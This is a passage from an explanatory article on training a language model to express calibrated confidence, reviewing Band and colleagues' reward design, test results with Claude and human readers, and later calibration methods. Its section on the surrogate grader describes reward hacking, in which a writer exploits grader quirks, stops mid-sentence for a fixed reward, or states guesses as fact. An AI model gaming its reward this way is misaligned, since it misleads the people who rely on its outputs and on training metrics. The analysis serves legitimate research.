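| 5 | 0.41 | 2.50 | −2.09 |

Band and colleagues used λ = 5. They prove that the reward is strictly proper whenever λ is greater than 1, even for forecasts that don't add up to 1. The proof compares the expected reward from reporting the true probabilities *p* with that from reporting some other numbers *f* with sum *Z*. The difference in favour of the truth is

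Σ *p* log(*p*/*f*) + λ|1 − *Z*|

A standard inequality shows that the first term is at least −log *Z*. If *Z* is below 1, then −log *Z* is positive, so both terms favour the truth. If *Z* is above 1, the first term can be negative, but log *Z* is always smaller than *Z* − 1, so a penalty of λ(*Z* − 1) outweighs it. If *Z* is exactly 1, the penalty vanishes and the ordinary log score remains, which is strictly proper already. (The same steps show that λ = 1 would also be enough.)

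### What the Maxim paragraph earns

The paragraph about Hiram Percy Maxim's invention for guns comes from the test questions, so it was never rewarded in training, but it illustrates the formula. Its probabilities (50% for the Maxim gun, 25% for the machine gun and 25% for the silencer, the correct answer) add up to 1, so there is no penalty, and the reward before adding the constant is the log score, −1.39.

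A paragraph that confidently names another invention would score minus infinity, which training can't use. Band and colleagues therefore replace any probability below 0.0001 with 0.0001, so that paragraph scores log 0.0001 ≈ −9.21. The hedged paragraph's best guess was also wrong, but it scores 7.82 higher because it mentions the right answer as a possibility. Giving the silencer even a 1% chance would raise the score to −4.61, about halfway between the minimum and zero.

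Two of the paragraph's three answers overlap, since the Maxim gun is a machine gun. A careful reader might add their two figures and assign a 75% probability to "machine gun", while keeping 50% for "Maxim gun" and 25% for "silencer". These beliefs are consistent with one another, but they add up to 1.5, so the penalty would be 2.5 and the reward would fall from −1.39 to −3.89 before the constant is added. The formula treats all answers as mutually exclusive, so it favours paragraphs whose alternatives do not overlap and can score the others wrongly.

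The reward also removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, which arises when a model is scored only on its confidence in its own answer. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model this way, using either the log score or the Brier score, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions. In Band and colleagues' method, the writer earns a high reward only if the reader gives the correct answer a high probability. A deliberate error leaves that answer with no probability and earns the minimum reward of −9.21.

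### Answers the writer cannot name

The proof that the reward is strictly proper assumes that a forecast can take any values, including the true probabilities. But a paragraph can name only a few answers, and the surrogate assigns zero probability to the rest. This matters when the writer has one candidate answer and no idea what else the answer could be.

Suppose the candidate is right 30% of the time. An honest paragraph gives it a 30% chance and says that the alternatives are unknown. The surrogate's probabilities then add up to 0.3, for a penalty of 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. The expected log score is 0.3 × log 0.3 + 0.7 × log 0.0001 ≈ −6.81, so the expected reward is −10.31. An overconfident paragraph that states the candidate as fact gets no penalty, so its expected reward is 0.7 × log 0.0001 ≈ −6.45, which is nearly 4 points higher.

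Most of that difference comes from the penalty, but removing it would not reverse the order. The honest paragraph would still be worse by 0.36 if the surrogate counted "something else" as an answer with a 70% chance, because probability given to "something else" doesn't count towards the correct answer. A writer with gaps in its knowledge therefore does best by being candid only if it can name nearly all the plausible answers. Otherwise, the writer gets a higher reward by dividing the full 100% among the answers it can name.

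The paper's sample paragraphs fit this pattern. Five give percentages for rival answers to the main question, and four of those divide the full 100% among named answers. The fifth gives *Treasure Island* 75% and "another book" 5%. These examples are too few to show where the pattern came from. The writer may have learned it from Claude's summaries before reinforcement learning began.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

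Reinforcement learning starts from the writer produced by summary distillation. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), with rewards calculated from the surrogate's forecasts using the formula. The run used each of the 40,000 requests about 19 times.

Each paragraph gets one reward, based on one question. The reward doesn't identify the sentence that earned it, so the model learns only over many paragraphs of PPO training that the percentage next to an answer affects the reward more than the closing remark about Maxim's place in history.

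Band and colleagues also subtract a *KL penalty* when the writer drifts from its starting point. The penalty is β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the paragraph is under the current writer than under the starting one. They tried a wide range of values for β and settled on 0.1. If a paragraph has 150 text fragments and training has made each of them 10% more probable, the penalty is 0.1 × 150 × log 1.1 ≈ 1.43. That is slightly more than the writer would gain by raising the reader's probability for the correct answer from 25% to 100%. Small changes spread over a whole paragraph can therefore cancel the gain from a large improvement in the forecast. The penalty is lower if the writer changes only a few important words, such as the percentages.

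### When the writer exploits the surrogate

The surrogate was trained on paragraphs that the writer produced before reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning changes the writing, the surrogate has to judge texts that differ more and more from its training examples, and the writer can be rewarded because of the surrogate's mistakes. If the surrogate overestimates the correct answer's probability whenever a paragraph contains a certain phrase, the writer will learn to use that phrase more often, whether or not it means anything to a person.

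Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking, and it is a general problem with learned rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the learned reward typically keeps rising while the quality it stands for levels off and then falls. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the two grows predictably with the amount of optimization. Retraining the grader on fresh judgements slows this growth, but each round helps less than the last. Band and colleagues trained their surrogate only once, before reinforcement learning started.

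They relied on other safeguards. The KL penalty keeps the writer's output close to the kind of text the surrogate learned from. The penalty on the sum of probabilities blocks wording that inflates the probabilities of all the answers at once, but not wording that leads the surrogate to a wrong probability for a single answer.

They also set the constant *C* to 5 and report that it reduced reward hacking. This is odd, because adding the same number to every reward leaves the ranking of paragraphs unchanged and so cannot move the optimum, though it can still affect how training proceeds. Perhaps PPO's reward predictor starts with estimates near zero. Without the constant, almost every early reward would then be negative and fall below the estimate, so training would push the writer away from whatever it had just written, good or bad. With the constant, the Maxim paragraph would earn 3.61, which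 is above the estimate, and training would reinforce it.

Another possible explanation is that some outputs get a fixed reward, without the added constant. If a training program gave every unfinished paragraph −1, for example, a writer whose honest paragraphs earned −1.39 on average would get a higher reward by stopping mid-sentence. Adding 5 to the reward for finished paragraphs removes that incentive. Band and colleagues do not say which kind of hacking they saw, so both explanations are guesses.

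The last safeguard was how Band and colleagues chose which version of the writer to keep. Every 20 steps, they measured the surrogate's rewards on 1,000 questions outside the training set and saved a copy of the writer. They shortlisted the five copies with the highest rewards, had Claude read their paragraphs for another 1,000 questions, and kept the copy with the lowest reader ECE. A writer that had learned to score well only with the surrogate would probably fail this test. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), another survey, describes a similar way to measure over-optimization, by comparing the grader used in training with a second grader kept out of training.

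Choosing by ECE alone could have favoured a writer that expresses the same middling confidence everywhere. The shortlist reduces this risk because it is based on the log score. However, the check is not fully independent, because the surrogate was trained to imitate Claude as a reader. The check would miss wording that misleads both in the same way, and only a test with human readers could reveal it.

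## Results on question answering with simulated and human readers

Band and colleagues tested the trained writing model on new questions, first with Claude as the reader and then with people. They published the results in 2024, and newer systems have since overtaken every model they compared. The figures are evidence about the training method but are of little use for judging current models.

### How the test worked

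As in training, the writer was asked for a paragraph on the topic of a question, and the reader used the paragraph to forecast the answer. *Accuracy* is how often the reader's top answer matched the reference answer in meaning, as judged by a Claude model. The reader got only one question per paragraph, so the results cover the paragraph's main claim but not the details around it.

The writer had trained only on TriviaQA. The test used 11,313 other TriviaQA questions, 10,638 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that Claude had rewritten as direct questions, 13,679 science exam questions from SciQ, and 1,515 expert-written biomedical questions from BioASQ.

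Claude can answer many of these questions without the paragraph. Band and colleagues told it to ignore the answers it already had, but later work on simulated readers suggests that this may not be enough. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which studies what people learn from science news, human readers answered 35.2% of the questions correctly, while a language model got 91.6% right when answering directly and 90.2% when given a persona. Its score fell to 39.1%, close to the human figure, only after the researchers restricted its memory, let it answer "I don't know" and changed how they sampled its responses. The TriviaQA test limits this problem because Claude first lists the answers that the paragraph offers and then gives probabilities only to those.

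The main baseline is a version of Llama 2 7B that Band and colleagues trained for factual accuracy alone. They used the same questions and PPO with the same learning rate and drift penalty, but the reward came from a model that predicted whether a paragraph gave the correct answer. Nothing in this training encouraged expressions of doubt, so the researchers set the reader's confidence to 100% for every answer. The ECE of a reader who is always certain equals 1 minus accuracy, so the baseline could lower its ECE only by getting more answers right.

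The researchers counted any paragraph that gave no answer as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence, whichever model wrote it.

### Accuracy and calibration with the simulated reader

Each cell gives accuracy, then reader ECE:

| Writer | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 trained for factuality | 63.3%, 0.367 | 64.1%, 0.359 | 56.1%, 0.439 | 38.0%, 0.620 |
| Llama 2 after summary distillation | 61.0%, 0.166 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 38.5%, 0.389 |
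| Llama 2 after decision-based reinforcement learning | 64.7%, 0.108 | 65.7%, 0.088 | 56.9%, 0.213 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Claude's summary of eight Llama 2 paragraphs | 63.7%, 0.112 | 64.5%, 0.104 | 57.9%, 0.295 | 40.4%, 0.374 |
| GPT-4 | 78.0%, 0.220 | 77.6%, 0.224 | 66.2%, 0.338 | 62.1%, 0.379 |
| GPT-4 asked to state probabilities | 77.7%, 0.212 | 78.0%, 0.207 | 68.5%, 0.304 | 62.3%, 0.356 |
| GPT-4 shown eight example summaries | 80.4%, 0.119 | 80.3%, 0.130 | 70.5%, 0.225 | 61.4%, 0.281 |

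On TriviaQA, the fully trained writer was at least as accurate as the factuality baseline, and its ECE was less than a third as large. The 95% confidence interval for ECE was 0.101 to 0.117 for the writer and 0.358 to 0.376 for the baseline. These intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had far more knowledge than Llama 2 but was also overconfident. Asking it to attach probabilities to uncertain claims barely changed its ECE, but putting eight hedged summaries in its prompt as examples lowered the ECE to 0.119. Band and colleagues' own writer, trained from Llama 2, had a similar ECE, which they take as evidence that a small model with weak knowledge can be well calibrated. However, GPT-4 needed only a prompt to reach similar calibration, while Llama 2 needed two stages of training and reached only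 0.257 with the same kind of prompt. Readers would also learn much more from GPT-4's paragraphs, which led to the right answer 80% of the time.

### What each stage of training added

When prompted with eight ordinary example paragraphs and no hedging, Llama 2 had an ECE of 0.381 on TriviaQA. Summary distillation lowered it to 0.166, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.108. Summary distillation therefore produced 79% of the improvement on TriviaQA, compared with 75% on Jeopardy, 58% on SciQ and 83% on BioASQ.

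ECE was easier to reduce in the first stage, though, because almost any expression of doubt helps a lot when a writer never hedges and is wrong more than a third of the time. The prompt with eight summaries also reduced ECE a lot.

Reinforcement learning can lower ECE by making more answers correct or by making the wording more cautious. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but if the reader was overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, reinforcement learning reduced average confidence on TriviaQA from about 78% to 76%, while accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.7%, so more correct answers would explain about two-thirds of the fall in ECE. On SciQ, average confidence would have fallen from 86% to 78%, and more cautious wording would explain four-fifths of the improvement.

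Training for factuality raised accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.2 percentage points over its starting point, and training on the reader's log score raised it by 3.8. These results show no sign that a model has to give up correct answers to express uncertainty.

The eight-paragraph summaries are a harder comparison, because summary distillation trains the model to imitate such text. When Claude read summaries of this kind directly, the ECE on TriviaQA was 0.112, compared with 0.166 for the model that had learned to imitate them in a single attempt. Reinforcement learning lowered the model's ECE to 0.108, which is within the margin of error of the summaries' 0.112.

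On SciQ, the trained writer did clearly better than the summaries (0.213 against 0.295). This may be because Llama 2 often makes the same scientific mistake in all eight paragraphs, whereas reinforcement learning penalizes confident errors however consistent they are. The writer was penalized only for errors on trivia, so this explanation holds only if its caution carried over to science.

For trivia, someone who can generate eight paragraphs and call a second model for each request could therefore skip the training. Kirchhof and colleagues give an idea of how long this takes with newer models and short answers. Sampling ten answers and summarizing them took 3.65 seconds on average, compared with 1.56 seconds for one answer. The summaries were also somewhat more accurate on one set of questions, where a model acting as judge found the correct answer in 76.0% of them, compared with 71.3% of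 the single answers.

### Away from the training questions

Jeopardy questions resemble TriviaQA questions, and the trained writer was slightly better calibrated on them. Its calibration was much worse on science questions. Its ECE of 0.342 on the biomedical questions in BioASQ is well below the factuality baseline's 0.620, but a reader who trusted its percentages there would be badly overconfident.

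If we again assume overconfidence at every level, the reader's average confidence was about 76% on TriviaQA (where accuracy was 65%), 75% on Jeopardy (66%), 78% on SciQ (57%) and 73% on BioASQ (39%). The writer seems to have learned how confident to be about trivia and kept roughly that level in subjects where it was less accurate. Part of the gap on BioASQ may come from paragraphs that gave no answer, since those count as fully confident errors.

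The paper's sample paragraphs show a similar habit of giving the top answer 70%. When the request was about the gene most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, the writer gave 70% to HEXA, which is correct. Another request asked which GTPases, a type of enzyme, amino acids need to activate the protein complex mTORC1. The writer gave 70% to mTORC1 itself, 20% to an enzyme called Rheb and 10% to the correct answer, the Rag GTPases. Its top answer was the complex that the enzymes help activate, yet that answer got the same 70% as HEXA. In a paragraph about elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals, the writer again split its confidence 70, 20 and 10, this time with the correct answer, "metalloids", in first place.

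### The human study

Claude had played a part in both stages of training before it served as the reader in the test. A writer that had learned to please Claude in particular would have looked good throughout, so Band and colleagues also had people read paragraphs on 1,008 TriviaQA questions. Each question came with three paragraphs, one from each of the main versions of Llama 2:

| Writer | Accuracy | ECE with human readers | 95% interval for ECE |
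|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for factuality | 59.6% | 0.404 | 0.374–0.434 |
| After summary distillation | 57.4% | 0.163 | 0.135–0.192 |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.1% | 0.116 | 0.091–0.145 |

These ECEs are close to those measured with Claude. Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE by 0.047 for people and by 0.058 for Claude, so little of the improvement seems to come from exploiting quirks of the simulated readers. The advantage over the factuality baseline is clear. The evidence that reinforcement learning helped is weaker, because the intervals before and after it overlap slightly.

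The human data also support setting the baseline's confidence to 100%. With human readers, the baseline's ECE of 0.404 equals its error rate, as it would if people had been certain of nearly every answer. Band and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.993 between the fixed value and people's confidence. A correlation with a constant is undefined, so it is unclear how they calculated this figure, but the match between ECE and error rate supports the choice without it.

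### Who the human readers were

The human readers were selected through two tests. First, 117 crowdworkers took a short test with one question and three paragraphs, and 32 gave the expected responses. Those 32 took a second test of about an hour, and the researchers hired the 15 who did best. Both tests used only paragraphs with unambiguous wording, but the main study used randomly chosen questions, including some whose paragraphs expressed doubt in vaguer terms.

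The researchers told the workers to interpret the paragraphs literally, and gave them examples with only numerical confidences to avoid suggesting a meaning for phrases such as "fairly sure". This made the task clear, but it also excluded the distrust of chatbots that readers outside the study may have learned. A distrustful reader might assign a 70% probability to an answer that the text states as fact, and would find the factuality baseline less misleading than these workers did.

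The workers also saw the correct answer. For each paragraph, they reported the probability of the top answer and whether that answer was right. Knowing the truth could have led some of them to report higher confidence in correct answers and lower confidence in wrong ones. This could affect their reports only slightly when a paragraph gives a percentage, but more when it says "I believe".

Five of the 15 workers had done perfectly on the hour-long test, but during the main study their agreement with Claude fell below 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Band and colleagues stopped working with these five and removed their labels, which left ten workers.

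Such a sudden drop looks more like carelessness than an unusual understanding of English. But Claude was a poor standard for judging the workers, because the study was meant to test whether Claude reads as people do. Removing the workers who disagreed with Claude most will have made the rest look more like it. The researchers could have avoided this by comparing the workers with one another, or by mixing in more test questions with agreed answers.

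### How far Claude can stand in for people

Despite this selection, agreement on confidence was only moderate. The correlation between Claude's confidence and people's was 0.63 for the fully trained writer's paragraphs, so Claude's confidence accounts for about 39% of the variation in people's. The correlation was 0.62 for the paragraphs written after summary distillation. Kappa for whether the top answer was correct was about 0.74 for both sets of paragraphs.

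People agreed with one another more than they agreed with Claude. For the fully trained writer, the correlation between different people's confidences was 0.89, though the researchers calculated this on only 5% of the examples, or about 50 questions. Inconsistency among people therefore doesn't seem to explain why they agreed only moderately with Claude. Some of the disagreement may come from paragraphs that express uncertainty in words without giving numbers. The sample about tanagers begins with "I believe a tanager is a type of bird", which one reader might treat as near certainty and another as 75% confidence.

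The ECEs of people and Claude could still match because ECE averages over many forecasts. If Claude reads more confidence than people do into some paragraphs and less into others, the differences partly cancel. Claude is therefore a reasonable substitute for human readers when comparing the average calibration of several writers, at least if those readers are attentive and literal. It is much less reliable for predicting what a particular person will conclude from a particular paragraph.

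The writer's style also made it easier to substitute simulated readers for human ones. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of the writer's confidence statements are fairly unambiguous, such as percentages. The study provides little evidence about how people understand words such as "likely".

### What ECE leaves open

Band and colleagues trained their writers with a proper score but do not report one for them, because a reader can give the correct answer zero probability, which makes the log score infinite. The Brier score would have avoided this problem, and they could also have calculated it for people from the confidence and correctness that the workers reported.

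The omission matters because a writer that was right 64.7% of the time and always conveyed 65% confidence would have an ECE of about 0.003, far better than any result in the tables. Two papers from 2026, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, still warn about this loophole.

The published figures are enough to show that the trained writer's advantage over the factuality baseline does not depend on it. The baseline's reader is always certain, so the top answer's Brier score is 1 when wrong and 0 when right, averaging 0.367 on TriviaQA. For a reader who has confidence *c* in answers that are right with frequency *a*, the average is again a sum of two terms, (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

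The first term, averaged over all levels of confidence, can't exceed the ECE, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. The second term can't exceed 0.647 × 0.353 = 0.228, its value when answers at every level are equally accurate and confidence doesn't help to separate right answers from wrong ones. The trained writer's Brier score is therefore at most about 0.108 + 0.228 = 0.336, ignoring small differences within bins, which is better than the baseline's 0.367.

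The same argument works for Jeopardy and BioASQ. On SciQ, the trained writer's Brier score is at worst 0.458 and the baseline's is 0.439, so the published figures don't show which is better.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy and lowered ECE, but it could also have made the writer's confidence more uniform, leaving readers less able to tell which answers to trust. These gains alone therefore don't settle the comparison between the two stages of training. Band and colleagues use reliability diagrams to rule out the extreme case, in which the writer expresses the same confidence everywhere. On TriviaQA, the writer from each stage conveys a wide range of confidence levels, and accuracy stays close to confidence across that range. However, the diagrams don't provide a single number for ranking the two versions.

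One such number is AUROC, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC measures only the ranking of answers, so it complements ECE. Damani and colleagues report accuracy, AUROC, Brier score and ECE together, which makes their results easier to interpret.

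### Evidence from newer models

The later studies closest to this one adapt parts of the method to newer models, but none repeats the full experiment. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) also uses a language model as the user and borrows the prompt that turns a question into an open-ended request. However, its writer model works from retrieved documents, and the user model receives the confidence separately from the text. The user model's prompt also encourages it to rely too heavily on what it reads, to imitate human decision-makers.

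Newer evidence suggests that supervised finetuning can produce much of the improvement in calibration. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) finds that most models' hedging is poorly calibrated unless a prompt or finetuning corrects it. Finetuning Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, improved its calibration and its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. On one set of short questions, the finetuned model's hedged wording predicted correctness better than stated percentages or a method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers.

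Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, edit a model's answers instead of training the model. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds and corrects that estimate using questions with known answers. It then looks up hedging phrases that convey the corrected confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer to include them. In tests on five open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B, the system improved calibration by up to 58% on questions of the kind used to fit the correction. It treats an answer as a single statement that is either right or wrong, so it does not deal with the many claims in a paragraph.

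Damani and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score, which is a proper score. Calibration improved substantially on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and accuracy did not fall. This supports using proper scores as rewards, but the model stated its confidence as a number after a single answer, and no reader was involved.

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to long answers, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained the models to attach a numerical confidence score to each sentence, so readers don't have to work out how confident the text is. They chose this over hedged prose, which they considered difficult to process and evaluate systematically.

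## Results on biographies: confidence claim by claim

The quiz tests used one question per paragraph, so they covered only its main claim. To examine the other claims, Band and colleagues had the same models write short biographies of 500 people and checked every statement. The names came from FActScore, a 2023 benchmark by Min and colleagues for checking long texts fact by fact. Band and colleagues had not trained the models to write biographies, so the test also shows how far the training carries over to a new task.

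### From a biography to a score

Claude 2 did most of the scoring. It split each biography into single claims, removed the subjective ones, and judged whether each remaining claim was correct by comparing it with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. A true claim that the passages don't mention may therefore count as false, which would make every writer look more overconfident than it is.

Claude also gave each claim a probability. If the text stated a percentage, Claude copied it. For verbal expressions, its prompt contained a table taken from a 1990 work by Thomas Wallsten, based on a study of what people understand by such phrases:

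| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 0.05 |
| Doubtful, improbable | 0.10 |
| Unlikely | 0.15 |
| Possible | 0.30 |
| Tossup | 0.50 |
| Good chance | 0.65 |
| Likely, probable | 0.75 |
| Almost certain | 0.95 |

Claude had to estimate values for phrases that were not in the table. It must have done so often, because the trained writer's three published biographies use none of the table's phrases. They use "I believe", "I am confident", "I am certain" and "I am uncertain whether". The results therefore depend partly on how Claude interpreted these expressions.

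Finally, the researchers pooled the claims from all 500 biographies and computed accuracy and ECE. They again set the confidence of models that don't hedge to 100%. The last column below adds accuracy and ECE to estimate average confidence, again assuming overconfidence at every level:

| Writer | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 trained for factuality | 39.9% | 0.601 | 100% |
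| Llama 2 after summary distillation | 44.5% | 0.301 | 75% |
| Llama 2 after reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 0.266 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 0.282 | 100% |
| GPT-4 asked to state probabilities | 76.0% | 0.210 | 97% |

The trained writer's ECE is less than half the factuality baseline's, but 0.266 is still a large error. A reader who took the text at face value would be about 73% sure of claims that are right 47% of the time. The writer's confidence was roughly the same as on the quiz questions, although more than half of its claims were now false.

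The hedging by Band and colleagues' small model still helps. The bound used for the quiz questions puts the model's Brier score at no more than about 0.515, compared with 0.601 for the factuality baseline. The comparison with GPT-4 is less meaningful. Band and colleagues note that their model has a lower ECE than GPT-4 without special instructions, but GPT-4 has that ECE because it never hedges and is right 72% of the time. When asked for probabilities, GPT-4 had the lowest ECE, mostly because it made fewer mistakes.

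### The biography of Rory Byrne

One of the published samples is about Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula One cars. Readers can check the text against two accounts of his career: Wits University's *Rory Byrne*, the citation for an honorary doctorate in 2005, and *Bob Constanduros talks to Ferrari's Rory Byrne*, an interview by Constanduros (2002).

According to these accounts, Byrne was born in Pretoria, South Africa, in 1944, studied chemistry and applied mathematics, and moved to England in 1973. He designed cars for Royale and then for Toleman, which became Benetton. He also spent about two years on a Formula One project at Reynard that came to nothing, and he joined Ferrari around the start of 1997. The trained writer's claims compare with this record as follows:

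| Claim | Confidence in the text | Check |
|---|---|---|
| He is a British engineer | "I believe" | Wrong, he is South African |
| He was a chief designer at Ferrari | 75% | Right |
| He was a chief designer at McLaren | 75% | Wrong |
| He designed cars for Benetton | 50% | Right |
| He designed cars for Williams | 50% | Wrong |
| He designed cars for Lotus | 50% | Wrong |
| He was born in Ireland or Scotland | "Uncertain" which | Wrong either way |
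| He won several design awards, including the "Loeb Award" | 90% | Neither account mentions any |
| He had a profound impact on Formula One cars | "Certain" | Fair, but a judgement |
| His designs helped teams succeed | Stated flatly | Right, but vague |

The six claims with percentages have an average confidence of 65%, but only two are right. The claim about the awards has the highest percentage, and those awards look invented (the well-known Loeb Awards are for business journalism). This is only one biography, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is similar across all 500.

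The sentence about Byrne's birthplace sounds modest, but it leaves the reader believing that he was born in one of two countries, both wrong. The nearest thing to support for Ireland is Byrne's remark to Constanduros that his father was of Irish stock.

The score also depends on how Claude divides sentences into claims. The text gives a single figure of 75% for Byrne having been chief designer for "teams like Ferrari and McLaren". This is false if treated as one claim, but half right if split into two claims at 75% each. If the writer meant a 75% chance that both were true, each claim should have a probability of at least 75%, but we can't tell from the text how much higher it should be.

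### Why the other claims might be calibrated

During reinforcement learning, the reward depended on only one answer per paragraph. For a paragraph about what type of creature a tanager is, that answer would be "bird", and statements about the tanager's diet or habitat could affect the reward only by changing how sure the reader was that a tanager is a bird.

The request in training was a rewording of the question, so the writer could also predict which claim would determine the whole reward. If the request had been "Write a paragraph about tanagers", and the question had been drawn at random from ten facts that such a paragraph might cover, each fact would have carried a tenth of the expected reward. The writer would then have gained from expressing honest confidence in all ten.

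With summary distillation, the model does learn to express its confidence in details as well as in the main answer, because it imitates Claude's summaries, which did so.

Reinforcement learning can improve the details only indirectly. The same network writes every sentence, so if it learns to express less confidence in weakly supported answers, it may also express less confidence in weakly supported details. The drift penalty works against this, because it penalizes changes in how the writer words a detail, and those changes don't increase the reward.

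The results are consistent with a small indirect effect. Summary distillation accounts for about 90% of the difference in ECE between the factuality baseline and the final writer. Reinforcement learning then lowered ECE by 0.035, compared with 0.058 on TriviaQA. The 95% intervals before and after it (0.292 to 0.314 and 0.253 to 0.280) don't overlap, so the choice of claims is unlikely to explain the drop. The implied average confidence fell by only about one percentage point, while accuracy rose by more than two. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from a higher share of correct claims, and the rest from more cautious wording.

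The writers express varying degrees of confidence throughout a text and are far less overconfident than a model that never hedges, but an ECE of 0.266 is too high to support Band and colleagues' conclusion that these statements of confidence are calibrated. Checking the details in the quiz paragraphs before and after reinforcement learning could isolate the effect of the reward, but they report no such comparison. Other methods avoid the difficulty by training on a verdict for every claim.

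### Accuracy through vagueness

The model trained only by summary distillation made a higher share of correct claims (44.5%) than the model trained for factuality (39.9%). Band and colleagues found this surprising because only the factuality model's training had rewarded correct answers. Their explanation is that models trained to express confidence make more claims that are less "precise" but still objective and correct.

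The biography results do not measure precision, but the quiz results support them. A quiz answer has to match a specific reference, so vagueness doesn't help, and the model trained for factuality was the more accurate of the two on TriviaQA.

The sample texts also offer some support. The factuality baseline's biography of Byrne contains six dates, and at least four of them belong to false claims, including a birth year of 1949 and a move to Williams in 1981. The trained writer's version contains no dates, only a reference to "the past few decades". But the other two published pairs of biographies don't show the same loss of dates.

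The trained writer more regularly finishes with something safe. In ten of its eleven published texts, counting all topics, it makes a broad statement at or near the end that it says it is "certain", "sure" or "confident" about. For example, it ends the paragraph about elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals by saying it is sure that a term for them exists. If a fact-checker counted that as a claim, it would be correct, and the writer's high confidence would be justified.

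Some forms of hedging lower accuracy. If a text gives three possible birthplaces with a percentage for each, at least two of them are wrong, however well the percentages are chosen. Any gain from vagueness has to make up for this loss as well.

A writer can also raise its accuracy by leaving claims out. Band and colleagues don't give the number of claims per biography, but the confidence intervals allow a rough estimate because they narrow as the number of claims grows. If the intervals came from resampling individual claims, the factuality baseline made about 14 checkable claims per biography, compared with 16 after summary distillation and 11 or 12 after reinforcement learning. On this estimate, reinforcement learning removed about three false claims and two true ones from each biography. That would not be surprising, since the reward gave no credit for correct details irrelevant to the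 question.

The share of correct claims can't distinguish a useful statement from a nearly empty one, but a reader's log score can. Suppose someone wants to know the year of Byrne's birth, believes what the text says, and spreads their belief evenly over the years it allows. With the same minimum probability of 0.0001 as in training, the scores are:

| Text | Counts as correct | Log score |
|---|---|---|
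| Born in 1949 | No | −9.21 |
| Born in the 20th century | Yes | −4.61 |
| Born in the 1940s | Yes | −2.30 |
| Born in 1944 | Yes | 0 |

The three true statements count equally towards accuracy, although the first tells the reader very little. A vague statement can be a good choice under the log score, because a writer that doesn't know the year scores much better with the right decade than with a confident wrong guess.

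### Choosing how vague to be

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a system that makes a claim less specific until the system can state it without hedging, instead of attaching a probability to the specific claim. Jiang and colleagues argue that refusing to answer can withhold useful information, while hedged answers are hard to use in later tasks.

The method works on one question at a time:

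1. A language model answers the question 100 times.
2. A second model groups answers with the same meaning. The largest group supplies the starting answer.
3. The second model builds larger and larger sets by adding the groups closest in meaning to those already included. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because a short phrase can describe neighbouring years.
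4. For each set, it writes a claim that covers the answers inside the set and excludes those outside it.

For the last step, the prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. Without this framing, the model tended to write a claim that left out the false answers. One of the researchers checked 53 of the claims by hand against the sampled answers. Of the answers that a claim covered, 81% belonged to its set, and the claims covered 91% of the answers in their sets.

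It remains to choose how large the set should be. This is the "conformal" part of the name. Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to decide how many possibilities a prediction must include in order to be right as often as the user requires. Here the adjustable threshold is the share of the 100 sampled answers that the claim must cover. The user sets a tolerable error rate ε and a small probability α that the guarantee fails. The method looks for a threshold that satisfies

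P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

A procedure called Learn-Then-Test accepts a threshold only if the results on the known questions make it implausible that the threshold's error rate is too high. Simpler procedures require the error rate to fall steadily as the set grows, which may not happen when a language model writes the claims. The guarantee covers the average over new questions of the same kind, not any single claim.

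Jiang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. They used half the questions to choose thresholds and the other half for testing. Accuracy rose as the claims covered more of the sampled answers. On the test questions, it stayed within the guaranteed range and close to the lower limit, which means the claims were not much vaguer than the target required. The same happened on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Simply asking the model to be less specific worked poorly, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" whatever accuracy the researchers requested.

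In one example, the model's most common answer for Pepi Litman's birthplace was Kyiv, which was wrong. The next version, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. Dropping "central or eastern" made it correct.

The method let the small model exceed GPT-4o's accuracy of only 38.2% on SimpleQA. But the grading instructions accept any correct generalization, so if the right answer is "lion", "something" passes. Since a model could get full marks by saying almost nothing, the accuracy figures show little about how useful the answers were without some measure of how specific they were.

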